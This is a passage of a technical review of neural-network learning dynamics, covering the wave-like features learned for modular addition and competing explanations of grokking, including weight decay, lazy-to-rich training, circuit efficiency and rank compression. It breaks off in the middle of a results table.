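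Others compare training to natural selection, with circuits as the individuals that compete. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this "circuit Darwinism" as poorly specified, because its predictions change greatly depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and the obvious definitions do not seem consistent with one another. CarolusRenniusVitellius used to regard such questions as details to settle later, but now thinks they are the main problem. The essay tentatively proposes looking for parts of a network that training strengthens or weakens together and treating those as circuits.

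*Fruit of Preterition*, a set of mathematical notes by the same writer, states a selection analogy without circuits. It compares a network's weights to a genome and its outputs to an organism's traits. In genetics, the G-matrix describes how inherited traits vary together. The notes match it with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step that changes the output on one example also changes the output on another. Both are well defined, but neither identifies separate individuals that compete.

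Even in a fully connected linear network, which is among the simplest kinds, many different arrangements of hidden units compute exactly the same function, so there is no definite answer to which unit carries a feature. When Kunin and colleagues applied their algorithm to such networks, they therefore had to replace dormant and active units with dormant and active directions. In their network for modular addition, a group of units carries each frequency, and training selects the frequency as a whole.

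## Which features does a network learn on modular addition, and how much data does it need?

Modular addition, the task in Kunin and colleagues' simulation, works like a clock face, with the count returning to 0 after $p-1$. With $p=7$, for example, $5+4$ gives 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. Kunin and colleagues trained their network on all $p^2$ pairs of numbers, but researchers can also train on some of the pairs and test on the rest.

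The usual encoding of a number is a list of zeros with a single 1, which doesn't show that 4 comes between 3 and 5. The network has to learn how the numbers are related from the training answers alone.

### Waves that solve the task

We can place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega=2\pi k/p$ and the frequency $k$ is the number of times the sequence from 0 to $p-1$ goes round. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and numbers that differ by $p$ land on the same point. With $p=7$ and $k=1$, the number 5 lies at 257 degrees and 4 at 206 degrees. These angles add up to 463 degrees, which is the same direction as 103 degrees, the position of 2.

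Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, explain how a few hidden units can do this. Suppose each unit squares its weighted sum. Unit $i$ has incoming weights $\cos(\omega a-\varphi_i)$ for the first number and $\cos(\omega b-\varphi_i)$ for the second, and the phases $\varphi_i$ are evenly spaced round the circle. The unit then outputs

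$$\big[\cos(\omega a-\varphi_i)+\cos(\omega b-\varphi_i)\big]^2=2\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big)\big[1+\cos(\omega(a+b)-2\varphi_i)\big]$$

The last term depends on $a+b$. If the outgoing weight for answer $c$ is $\cos(\omega c-2\varphi_i)$ and there are five units, the unwanted terms cancel and the score for answer $c$ is

$$5\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

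This score is largest at the correct answer. For $5+4$ with $p=7$, the correct answer 2 scores 4.1, answers 1 and 3 score 2.5, and the others score below zero. For $5+1$, the correct answer 6 still scores highest, but only 0.25, because the first factor is close to zero when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle.

A single frequency also gives neighbouring answers almost the same score when $p$ is large. At $p=67$ and $k=1$, the answer next to the correct one gets 99.6 per cent of the correct answer's score. Networks therefore tend to combine several frequencies. When Pearce and colleagues trained 24 ReLU units on this task, the units learned frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26.

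He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained 512 ReLU units on all pairs with $p=23$. Every unit ended up with a single frequency and an outgoing phase twice its incoming phase, and together the units covered all 11 possible frequencies. They proved that when such a network uses squaring units with evenly balanced phases, its scores have one peak at $a+b$ and two false peaks, half as high, at $2a$ and $2b$.

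Replacing the ReLU with a square or absolute value after training left accuracy at 100 per cent, but replacing it with a linear function or a cube reduced accuracy to about 4 per cent, no better than guessing. The solution therefore depends on the part of the ReLU that treats positive and negative sums alike, which is a good reason to use squaring units in the theory.

### Memorising the same pairs

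A squaring unit could instead have a weight of 1 for "the first number is 3", a weight of 1 for "the second number is 6", and zeros elsewhere. It outputs 4 for the pair (3, 6), 1 for pairs that match in one position, and 0 for the rest. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) compares how many units the two strategies need. Memorising every pair separately takes $p^2$ units, while $2p-2$ are enough for waves. With $p=71$, that is 5,041 against 140.

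Trained networks seldom memorise so neatly. He and colleagues trained a network on 75 per cent of the pairs, and each unit still contained a mixture of frequencies after the network had fitted them. The network first memorised pairs that appeared in the training set in both orders, such as $3+6$ and $6+3$. While it did so, its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero, and it learned those later. The network's architecture gives both orders the same output, so the two examples push the weights in the same direction, as we would expect from the averaging argument.

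A network can have periodic weights and still memorise its training data. Pearce and colleagues found a small network, trained without weight decay, that began to generalise and then switched to memorising with periodic weights.

### How the hidden layer gets a useful signal

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives wave-like weights that solve the task in a two-layer network. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that the existence of such a solution does not explain why gradient descent finds it. Tian's theory addresses this question for two-layer networks by dividing training into three stages.

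Let $F$ be the table of hidden outputs, with one row per training example and one column per unit. Let $V$ be the outgoing weights and $Y$ the correct answers, and let a tilde mean that the average over examples has been subtracted. The signal that reaches the hidden layer gives the change in each hidden output that would reduce the squared loss fastest:

$$G=(\tilde Y-\tilde FV)V^{\top}$$

At first $V$ is small and random, so $G$ is noise. But the output layer immediately begins to learn from the random hidden features. While $V$ is small, the residual is nearly $\tilde Y$, and gradient flow gives $V\approx t\,\tilde F^{\top}\tilde Y$ after a short time $t$. Substituting this into $G$ gives

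$$G\approx t\,\tilde Y\tilde Y^{\top}\tilde F$$

The matrix $\tilde Y\tilde Y^{\top}$ links examples that have the same answer. If a unit by chance responds more strongly than average to pairs whose answer is 2, the training signal pushes up its output on every training pair with that answer.

During this first stage the hidden weights hardly move, so training is lazy. The output layer fits the training pairs using random features, which shrinks the residual and with it the signal. Without weight decay, the signal shrinks exponentially if the output layer can fit the data exactly. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ keeps the output layer just short of a perfect fit, which leaves a signal of the same useful form, with size proportional to $\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is small. Weight decay therefore acts as a learning rate for the hidden features, which should take time proportional to $1/\lambda$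 to emerge.

In *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, Xu (2026) repeated Tian's experiment with 2,048 squaring units, $p=71$ and 40 per cent of the pairs. The table shows how many epochs (passes through the training data) the network needed to generalise.

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Epoch of generalisation | $\lambda$ × epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1,527 (one run) | 0.015 |
| 0.00005 | 312 | 0.016 |
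| 0.0001 | 174 | 0.017 |
| 0.0002 | 101 | 0.020 |
| 0.0005 | 102 | 0.051 |

The prediction holds well for weak weight decay. Increasing weight decay above 0.0002 no longer helped, so something else must limit the speed there. Without weight decay, none of 15 runs generalised within 400 epochs.

A network can also get a useful signal without weight decay, since the signal already has the right form before the output layer has fitted the data. Tian reasoned that setting the outgoing weights to zero at the start would remove the initial noise. This made networks generalise sooner at $p=41$, 89 and 127, and up to ten times faster in deeper networks with few examples. In another experiment, Tian replaced the output layer at every step with its best fit to the current hidden features. The network still learned to generalise, more slowly than usual at $p=23$ but faster at $p=41$, 89 and 127. These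 interventions are better evidence for the first stage than the timing alone, because they change the signal directly.

### The energy that each unit climbs

In the formula for $G$, the column for one unit depends only on that unit's own outputs, so in the second stage the units learn independently. Tian proves that each unit's incoming weights $w$ then follow gradient ascent on an energy function:

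$$E(w)=\frac12\big\lVert \tilde Y^{\top}\sigma(Xw)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $X$ contains the training inputs, one per row. If every answer appears equally often, this is the same as

$$E(w)=\frac12\sum_h (z_h-\bar z)^2$$

where $z_h$ is the unit's total output over all training pairs with answer $h$, and $\bar z$ is the average of these totals. A unit has high energy if it responds much more to some answers than to others. Tian fixes the length of $w$ at 1, since the energy could otherwise grow without limit.

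Suppose the training set contains all $p^2$ pairs, and a squaring unit has weight $u_a$ for the first number and $v_b$ for the second. Its output is

$$(u_a+v_b)^2=u_a^2+v_b^2+2u_av_b$$

Among the pairs with a given answer, every number appears exactly once in each position. The first two terms therefore add the same total to every answer, so only the product $2u_av_b$ affects the energy. A linear unit would have zero energy for the same reason, so it would have nothing to learn.

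This product splits neatly into frequencies. Let $c_k$ be the share of the squared weights that belongs to frequency $k$, and suppose that $u$ and $v$ have the same length and the same shares. For odd $p$, the energy is then

$$E=\frac p4\sum_k c_k^2,\qquad \sum_k c_k=1$$

A unit with a single frequency has energy $p/4$, and an equal mixture of two frequencies has $p/8$. Moving a small share $\varepsilon$ from a pure frequency to another one lowers the sum from 1 to about $1-2\varepsilon$. Every pure frequency is therefore a local maximum, and Tian proves that there are no others. (Tian's published maximum is $p/16$ because the proof omits the factor 2 in the product term. The omission does not affect comparisons between maxima.)

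All these maxima are equally high, so the starting weights determine which frequency a unit learns. He and colleagues describe how frequencies compete within a unit when both layers train together from small weights. A frequency grows faster when it is strong in both layers and when its outgoing phase is close to twice its incoming phase. Growth and alignment speed each other up, which is a form of layer feedback, so one frequency comes to dominate the unit.

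Tian's theorem also covers other finite groups (finite sets with an operation that can be undone), including those where the order of the elements in the operation matters. These groups have matrix-valued features of some dimension $d$ instead of waves, and the energy of a maximum is proportional to $1/d$.

### How many examples keep the waves stable?

With only some of the pairs, the cancellation in the energy calculation is no longer exact and the frequencies interfere with one another. Tian proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the maxima survive if the number of randomly chosen training examples satisfies

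$$n\gtrsim d^2\,p\,\log(p/\delta)$$

The symbol $\gtrsim$ means that the bound holds up to a constant that the theorem does not specify. For modular addition $d=1$, so the number of examples needed per answer grows only as the logarithm of $p$. This is because the interference shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log(p/\delta)/(n/p)}$, and a feature of dimension $d$ remains a local maximum while the interference is below about $1/d$.

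The required share of all pairs therefore falls as the task grows. The following values leave out the constant and $\delta$, so only the trend is meaningful.

| $p$ | All pairs | $p\ln p$ | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 529 | 72 | 13.6% |
| 71 | 5,041 | 303 | 6.0% |
| 127 | 16,129 | 615 | 3.8% |

Tian tested this trend with 2,048 hidden units and 20 runs per setting. The tasks used prime and composite values of $p$, combinations of several smaller clocks, and groups in which the order of the inputs matters. In each case a sharp boundary separated failure from success on new pairs, and its position closely followed the predicted $\log p/p$. The theorem shows only that the energy function has good maxima, and this match is evidence that networks reach them.

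### What replaces the waves when data are scarce

With $p=127$, a unit that responds whenever the first number is 5 has zero energy if the training set contains all pairs, because every answer occurs exactly once with 5. A pure wave has an energy of about 32. If the training set is a random 20 per cent of the pairs, only about 25 of the 127 answers occur with 5, and the unit's energy rises to about 10 while the wave's falls to about 1.4.

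The energy now favours a unit that records which answers happened to occur with 5, because chance patterns in the training sample influence it more strongly than the rule does. That record hurts accuracy on new pairs, because the correct answers for the held-out pairs that start with 5 are the ones that never occurred with it in training.

Tian analyses an extreme case in which the training set contains only one answer. The highest-energy unit then memorises, in a way that depends on the activation function $\sigma$. If three pairs make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the data, a squaring unit puts all its weight on the most common pair, while a ReLU unit responds to all three in the ratio 5:3:2. The calculation does not subtract the average labels. Doing so would make the energy zero when there is only one answer, so the case is best read as an illustration.

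Between these extremes, both kinds of maxima can exist at once, and the learning rate affects which kind a network reaches. Tian trained networks on 20 per cent of the pairs at $p=127$ with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. At learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the networks learned waves. At 0.005, they learned features that had much higher energy but did not generalise. Tian's explanation is that small steps keep a unit near the wave it first approaches, whereas large steps can carry it to a higher maximum. With plenty of data, networks still learn the waves when the steps are larger, and they do so sooner.

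These memorising features also differ from the memorisation in the first stage, when the hidden weights are still almost random and only the output layer has fitted the training pairs. Feature learning can move a network past that early memorisation, but more of it does not remove memorising features, because the energy favours them.

### When units start to interact

As the hidden weights move away from their random starting values, the outputs of different units become correlated. The signal to one unit then depends on the others, and the third stage begins. Take two units whose centred outputs $f_1$ and $f_2$ have length 1 and overlap $\rho$. With weak weight decay, the formula for the signal to unit 1 no longer contains $f_1$ but

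$$\frac{f_1-\rho f_2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The part of $f_1$ that unit 2 already provides no longer appears. Tian proves a version for any number of units. If two units are still similar after accounting for all the others, each enters the other's signal with a negative sign, which pushes them apart.

Xu checked the sign for the 200 most similar pairs of units. Agreement rose from 86.5 per cent at epoch 50 to 98.5 per cent at epoch 300 with squaring units, and reached 100 per cent with ReLUs. This is a weak test, because the rule follows from matrix algebra for any weights, and the mismatches probably come from approximation or rounding. Xu's similarity measurements are more informative. Over the same period, the typical similarity within the top pairs of squaring units rose from 0.20 to 0.64, so the repulsion did not stop the most similar units from becoming more alike. With 2,048 units and only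 35 frequencies, many units must share a frequency.

The interaction also directs units towards whatever is missing. Suppose the network has fully learned a set $S$ of frequencies. Tian proves that the energy for the remaining units becomes

$$E_S=\frac p4\sum_{k\notin S}c_k^2$$

The learned frequencies no longer contribute to the energy, and only the missing ones remain as maxima. Alternating gradient flows predict the same shift for this task. Competition through the residual therefore helps the network learn the different frequencies it needs.

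If units learned independently and all 35 frequencies were equally likely, it would take about 145 units on average to learn every frequency. Tian argues that Muon, the optimiser that equalises changes across directions, reduces this number by weakening the pull towards frequencies that other units have already learned. In a simplified model that trains units one after another, the average falls to about 63 for one choice of starting distribution. In experiments at $p=71$ with few hidden units, Muon reached a lower loss on new pairs than Adam.

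Equalising the changes helps in modular addition but made networks generalise worse in the routing experiments by Dragutinović and colleagues, because the tasks present different risks. A network with few units may miss a useful frequency in modular addition, and equalising helps it find weaker ones. In the routing task, the strongest direction was the shared solution, and equalising removed its advantage over the separate pathways.

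### What the proofs assume

| Assumption | Result that needs it | Experiments that relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Very many hidden units with random weights, and inputs that all overlap equally | The form of the signal once the output layer has fitted the data | All of them, since widths are finite and pairs that share a number overlap more than others |
| Squaring units | The list of maxima, the sample threshold and the shift to missing frequencies | Tian found distorted waves in the first layer of ReLU networks with two to four layers |
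| Squared loss and gradient flow | The signal and the energy function | He and colleagues found waves with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and an optimiser similar to Adam |
| Complex-valued weights | The claim that $2p-2$ units are enough | Networks with ordinary weights also generalised, though usually with more units |
| Units that train one after another | The advantage of Muon | Tian trained all units together |
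| A task with group structure | The maxima and the sample threshold | None |

The last assumption is the most restrictive. The energy function applies to any inputs, but its maxima are known only because every number plays the same role in modular addition. Most real data lack this symmetry. The theory also does not predict how long the transitions between stages take.

Networks can generalise long before their features are as clean as the theory's maxima. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) measured how much of the variation in the hidden outputs depends only on $a+b$. In ReLU networks with $p=31$, trained with updates similar to Muon's, this share had risen from 0.02 to only about 0.12 by the time accuracy on new pairs passed 90 per cent. Even an ideal network of squaring units would reach only 0.4, because squaring also produces terms in $a-b$, $2a$ and $2b$.

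The architecture can also stop a network from finding waves it could represent. Pearce and colleagues' network of 24 ReLU units did not generalise when they trained its two weight matrices directly, even with weight decay. It generalised only when they wrote at least one matrix as a product of two smaller ones, which changes how weight decay and gradient descent act on it.

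## Why do some networks memorise first and generalise much later?

In most of the calculations so far, a network settles on its features while its training error is still falling. Some networks instead fit every training example, stay near chance on new examples for thousands of further steps, and only then generalise.

Power, Burda and colleagues discovered this delay and named it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, on some of the entries in tables of operations such as modular addition and division, then tested them on the rest. For division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data, the network fitted the training entries in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000.

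The delay was longest when the network had barely enough data to generalise. One task used a table of the results of combining permutations of five objects. When the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the entries, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. The time to fit the training entries stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much larger training sets, accuracy on training and new entries tended to rise together. For the formula $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even when training on 95 per cent of the table.

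Power and colleagues tried several changes to training, and weight decay helped most. It more than halved the data needed compared with most of the others. But the million-step run used no weight decay, and any complete explanation of grokking has to account for both facts.

### What moves the weights once the data are fitted?

Pope's argument ran into the problem that an exact fit leaves no residual to strengthen a generalising feature.

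A classifier can reach perfect accuracy while its residual is still substantial, because it only needs the correct output to be the largest. With cross-entropy, the residual never reaches zero, because the loss keeps falling as the outputs grow. Weight decay also changes the weights even when the residual is zero.

The worked example with one shared and two private features on separate two-layer paths shows what weight decay can do. Suppose the private contribution $M$ starts at 0.1 and the shared contribution $G$ at 0.0001. Gradient flow fits the training examples in about seven units of time, with $M=0.99$ and $G=0.01$, so the network outputs 0.01 instead of 1 on a new example. Without weight decay, further training leaves that output at 0.01.

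Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ changes the equations to

$$\frac{dG}{dt}=2G(r-\lambda),\qquad \frac{dM}{dt}=M(r-2\lambda)$$

The network now stops slightly short of a perfect fit. From then on $G+M$ hardly changes, which fixes the residual at

$$r\approx\frac{2\lambda}{1+G}$$

This is more than $\lambda$, so the shared feature grows, and less than $2\lambda$, so the private features shrink. Substituting it into the first equation gives

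$$\frac{dG}{dt}\approx 2\lambda\,\frac{G(1-G)}{1+G}$$

With $\lambda=0.001$, $G$ passes 0.5 after about 2,600 units of time and 0.9 after about 4,500. The network takes hundreds of times longer to generalise than to fit the data, and halving the weight decay would double the delay.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, prove that weight decay leaves a residual of this kind in a much larger class of networks trained with the squared loss. The outputs of these networks are multiplied by $c^D$ when all weights are multiplied by $c$. For a two-layer ReLU network without offsets, $D=2$. As long as the features stay fixed, the share of each component of the target that remains unfitted is

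$$\frac{D\lambda}{\Lambda+D\lambda}$$

where $\Lambda$ measures how easily changes in the weights alter the output along that component. With $D=2$ and $\lambda=0.001$, the network leaves 0.2 per cent of a component with $\Lambda=1$ unfitted, but 17 per cent of one with $\Lambda=0.01$. The largest relative errors therefore remain where the current features are weakest, and these errors can go on to strengthen the missing features. Tian's theory of modular addition relies on the same leftover signal. Pracher and colleagues assume that correcting an output also makes it easier to change in the same direction. This agrees with their measurements but does not follow from their theorem.

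Experiments tested the theory by training networks on modular addition with 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. When weight decay was weak, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay, as predicted. The same relationship held for a small transformer.

Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that the rule alone isn't evidence that features are changing. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives the same timing for linear models, whose features are fixed. In these models, some combinations of weights affect outputs on new data but not on the training data. Only weight decay acts on these combinations, so their random initial values fade slowly. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also reports delayed generalisation in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method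 without trained hidden units. Delayed generalisation therefore has at least two possible causes, the slow growth of useful features and the slow fading of random initial values.

### A late move into the rich regime

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a network groks when it first fits the data lazily, using its random initial features, and learns better features only later. They studied a two-layer network in which each hidden unit turns its weighted sum $h$ into $h+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}h^2$. The target was the square of a single weighted sum of the $D$ inputs. At the start, this network can fit linear functions far more easily than quadratic ones. Training therefore first moves it towards a mostly linear fit to the training data, which raises the error on new data. Later, the hidden units' weights turn towards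 the direction of the target's weights, and the error falls.

The network would need on the order of $D^2$ examples to learn the target using only its initial features, but on the order of $D$ may be enough if it can change them. Delayed generalisation occurs between these two amounts, where the lazy solution, which relies on the initial features, fails but the data still determine a better one. Weight decay is not needed, because the training loss after the lazy phase is low but not zero, and the remaining error keeps changing the direction of the hidden units' weight vectors.

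To test this, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant $\alpha$. Larger values make training lazier. They also divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ to keep the initial fitting speed the same. Raising $\alpha$ lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. In another test, they varied how well the labels matched the initial features. The network generalised at once when the match was good, after a delay when it was moderate, and never when it was bad.

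These results count against an earlier explanation based on the overall size of the weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) found that the training loss is low for a wide range of weight sizes, but the loss on new data is low only for a narrow range. On this view, a network that starts with large weights fits the training data early and generalises once weight decay has shrunk its weights into the narrow range. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. But Kumar and colleagues removed the delay on handwritten digits by changing only $\alpha$ and keeping the starting weights the same. They also trained a network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, and its weights grew while it grokked. Large starting weights probably matter because they make training lazy.

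Nam and colleagues attribute the lazy phase to a lack of feedback between layers, and grokking to a poor starting point. If they are right, shrinking the initial weights, scaling down the output or enlarging the target should each shorten the delay, because each lowers the ratio of initial weights to target.

The evidence is weaker for transformers. Kumar and colleagues also removed the delay in a transformer by lowering $\alpha$, but *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) shows that the direction of the effect depends on the learning rate. Dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ is the right correction for plain gradient descent with the squared loss. Transformers usually train with cross-entropy and AdamW, an optimiser that already adjusts for the size of the gradient, so the correction mainly makes the steps smaller. A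 larger $\alpha$ delayed generalisation when Singh and colleagues applied the correction, but a smaller $\alpha$ delayed it when they kept the learning rate fixed. The experiment by Kumar and colleagues therefore can't show that laziness causes the delay in transformers. This doesn't affect the results for two-layer networks trained by plain gradient descent.

### Different biases early and late in training

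Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that weight decay can end a lazy phase abruptly. They multiply a fixed set of random starting weights by a large factor $A$, arrange for the initial output to be zero, and train with weak weight decay. At first the weights shrink steadily while keeping almost the same direction:

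$$\theta(t)\approx A e^{-\lambda t}\,\theta_{\text{init}}$$

As long as $Ae^{-\lambda t}$ is large, turning the weights by a minute angle changes the outputs enough to fit the data, and the features stay as they were. When this factor gets close to 1, that is no longer possible and the features have to change. The switch comes at about

$$t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln A$$

With $\lambda=0.001$, the switch comes after 2,300 units of time if $A=10$ and after 4,600 if $A=100$. Multiplying the starting weights by ten therefore adds a fixed amount to the delay, while halving the weight decay doubles it. The switch itself becomes very short relative to the delay as $A$ grows, so the proof also explains why the transition is sudden.

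Before the switch, the network is close to the best solution its initial features allow. Afterwards it approaches a solution that fits the data with the smallest possible weights. In diagonal linear networks, the early solution corresponds to the $\ell_2$ solution that Woodworth and colleagues obtained from large starting weights, and the late one to the $\ell_1$ solution they obtained from small starting weights, so a single training run can reach both. When the labels depended on only three of many inputs, the late solution worked on new data but the early one did not.

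The theorem does not guarantee that the late solution generalises better than the early one. Lyu and colleagues constructed data on which the early solution generalises better. The network reached perfect accuracy on new examples, but much later that accuracy fell sharply, which they call "misgrokking". Weight decay moves a network towards small weights, so it helps generalisation only if the generalising solution needs smaller weights than the alternatives.

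Lyu and colleagues also point out that the size of the weights can't be the whole explanation. In a ReLU network without offsets, multiplying all weights by the same positive number changes no classification. Large weights can therefore represent every classifier that small weights can, so weight size must matter through its effect on training.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the slow phase geometrically. The weight settings with zero training loss form a continuous surface. A network quickly reaches this surface near its lazy solution, and weak weight decay then moves it along the surface towards smaller weights. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) shows that delayed generalisation occurs in a broad family of deep networks if the training error becomes small before weight decay has smoothed out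 fluctuations in the network's output between the training points, and the network then stays close to a perfect fit for long enough. The analysis doesn't identify the features that the network learns in the meantime.

### Circuits that achieve more with smaller weights

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why the generalising solution might need smaller weights. It calls a circuit efficient if it produces large outputs from small weights. With cross-entropy, larger outputs on the correct answers reduce the loss, while weight decay penalises the weights that produce them. If a memorising circuit and a generalising one both fit the training data, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. Grokking follows if the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

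Efficiency depends on the number of training examples. A memorising circuit has to store something new for nearly every additional example, so it needs larger weights to keep producing the same outputs, whereas a generalising circuit already produces the correct output for the new example. Varma and colleagues conclude that memorising is more efficient below a critical dataset size and generalising is more efficient above it.

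In the model with separate two-layer paths, a path with two equal weights and product $c$ has squared weights that add up to $2c$. To give $N$ examples an output of 1 through their private features, the network needs $N$ paths with $c=1$, whose squared weights add up to $2N$. A shared feature a tenth as large needs a single path with $c=10$, whose squared weights add up to 20. The two sums are equal at ten examples, so this is the critical size. It is also the threshold at which the shared feature's push overtook the private ones in the earlier calculation. The critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, $\lambda$, because changing $\lambda$ multiplies both penalties by the same number.

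Varma and colleagues tested their prediction about efficiency on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. Networks that could only memorise, because their labels were random, needed larger weights to produce the same outputs when the training set grew, while networks that had learned the general solution did not. However, efficiency varied a lot with the random starting weights, and a few memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

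They also predicted that grokking could run backwards, which they call "ungrokking". They trained a network on all the pairs, so that it learned the general solution, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell almost to zero, and this size was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. Ungrokking is the best evidence for their explanation, because the idea that useful features merely arrive late does not imply that a network should lose them again. It also fits Lyu and colleagues' result, since with too few examples the solution with the smallest weights may be the memorising one.

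Near the critical size, neither circuit should have a clear advantage, and a network might learn a mixture of both. Of 200 runs trained on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible pairs, at least six finished with intermediate accuracy after a delay. This is weaker evidence, because the theory allowed such mixtures but didn't require them, and some of these runs might have generalised fully with more training.

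Efficiency doesn't explain why the generalising circuit is slow to learn. Varma and colleagues simulated two ready-made circuits and slowed the generalising one by representing its strength as a product of two weights, one of which started very small. The slowness in their simulation therefore comes from layer feedback from a small starting value, but they list its cause in real networks as an open question. They also assume that no circuits exist between full memorisation and full generalisation. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's lead authors, had made the same assumption when he disagreed with Pope.

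### Grokking without weight decay

These explanations are compatible when weight decay is present. The network first fits its data in the lazy regime. Weight decay then moves it into the rich regime, where it comes to use the more efficient solution if there are enough examples. Varma and colleagues accept that their account does not fully explain runs without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits in a similar way, and that weight decay adds to this effect.

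Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* that grokking can occur without weight decay. They used the same four clusters as Frei and colleagues, also with some labels flipped, but placed the centres closer together relative to the random variation around them. The data has so many dimensions that any two training examples are almost at right angles.

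After one step of gradient descent, the network fits every training label, including the flipped ones, but does no better than guessing on new examples. At that point it acts approximately like a linear classifier, which can memorise each example's label when the examples are nearly at right angles to each other, but cannot represent XOR. Over further steps, the hidden units turn towards the cluster centres through the random feature amplification that Frei and colleagues described. For training sets of $n$ examples, the theorem guarantees almost perfect accuracy on new, correctly labelled examples from about $Cn^{0.01}$ steps, where $C$ is a constant, up to $\sqrt n$ steps. The network still fits the flipped labels throughout.

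The theorem requires such small steps that the outputs stay close to zero, so the loss has barely fallen even though the network predicts every training label correctly. The residual never vanishes, so each example still pushes on the weights about as hard as it did at the start. In the paper's illustration, the hidden units had lined up with the cluster centres by step 15. The proof therefore explains a delay in accuracy but not a case like modular division, where the training loss is tiny for hundreds of thousands of steps.

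Experiments disagree about how much weight decay matters, apparently because they use different networks and losses. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a network of 128 squaring units on addition modulo 97 with the squared loss. It generalised after about 12,700 steps without weight decay and after 13,400 with a decay of 0.1, so weight decay did not determine when it generalised. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), by contrast, every network trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate weight decay generalised, and none without weight decay did so in the time allowed. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a model with only 12,000 weights trained on addition modulo 10 generalised in 20 per cent of runs without decay, in 90 per cent with a decay of 0.1 and in none with a decay of 1.0, which was strong enough to prevent learning.

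A network that hasn't generalised within a fixed number of steps might still do so later. Lyu and colleagues found that their ReLU network on modular addition eventually generalised without weight decay, but gradually instead of suddenly. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which the delay also persists without weight decay, while regularisation determines whether the network can reach a given accuracy. The lazy-to-rich account covers more of these cases than circuit efficiency does, because either leftover error or weight decay can drive the late change in features. Of the two accounts, however, only circuit efficiency predicts which features the network will end up using.

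### Does compression cause generalisation?

When networks grok, their weight matrices usually come to rely on fewer independent directions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that this compression helps cause grokking, because weight decay favours matrices with few directions and this pushes the network towards a solution that generalises. Mehendale and Chopra tested whether compression comes before grokking and whether forcing it helps.

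They measured compression by effective rank. Any matrix splits into independent directions with strengths $\sigma_i$, called singular values. If $p_i$ is the share of the total that belongs to direction $i$, the effective rank is

$$\text{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

It equals $k$ if $k$ directions are equally strong and the rest are zero.

In one experiment, 30 one-layer transformers were trained on addition modulo 97, using 30 per cent of the pairs. The 29 that generalised had all fitted their training data within 250 steps, but their accuracy on new pairs reached 95 per cent between step 6,500 and step 21,000, depending on the run. The effective rank of the weights that feed the transformer's hidden ReLU units fell most steeply about 900 steps after accuracy reached 95 per cent, whether the network generalised early or late. If this compression followed from memorising, it would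 have come at roughly the same step in every run. The fall in rank began about 1,900 steps before accuracy reached 95 per cent, but by then accuracy had already started to rise in 28 of the 29 networks.

In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) found an even longer lag of 10,000 steps or more in the embedding, the matrix that turns each number into values the network can use. The lag depended on the architecture. In one transformer, 87 per cent of the compression had happened by the time the network generalised. With layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values to a standard size, only 25 per cent had.

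Timing can't establish cause, so Mehendale and Chopra also limited the rank of a matrix from the start of training by writing it as a product of two narrower ones. Writing a matrix as a product changes how gradient descent acts on it even when the rank is unrestricted, so the fair comparison is with a matrix written as a product that can still reach full rank. The following results come from five runs per setting, and the average times include only runs that generalised.

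| Matrix | Rank limit | Runs that generalised | Average steps to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither written as a product | None | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
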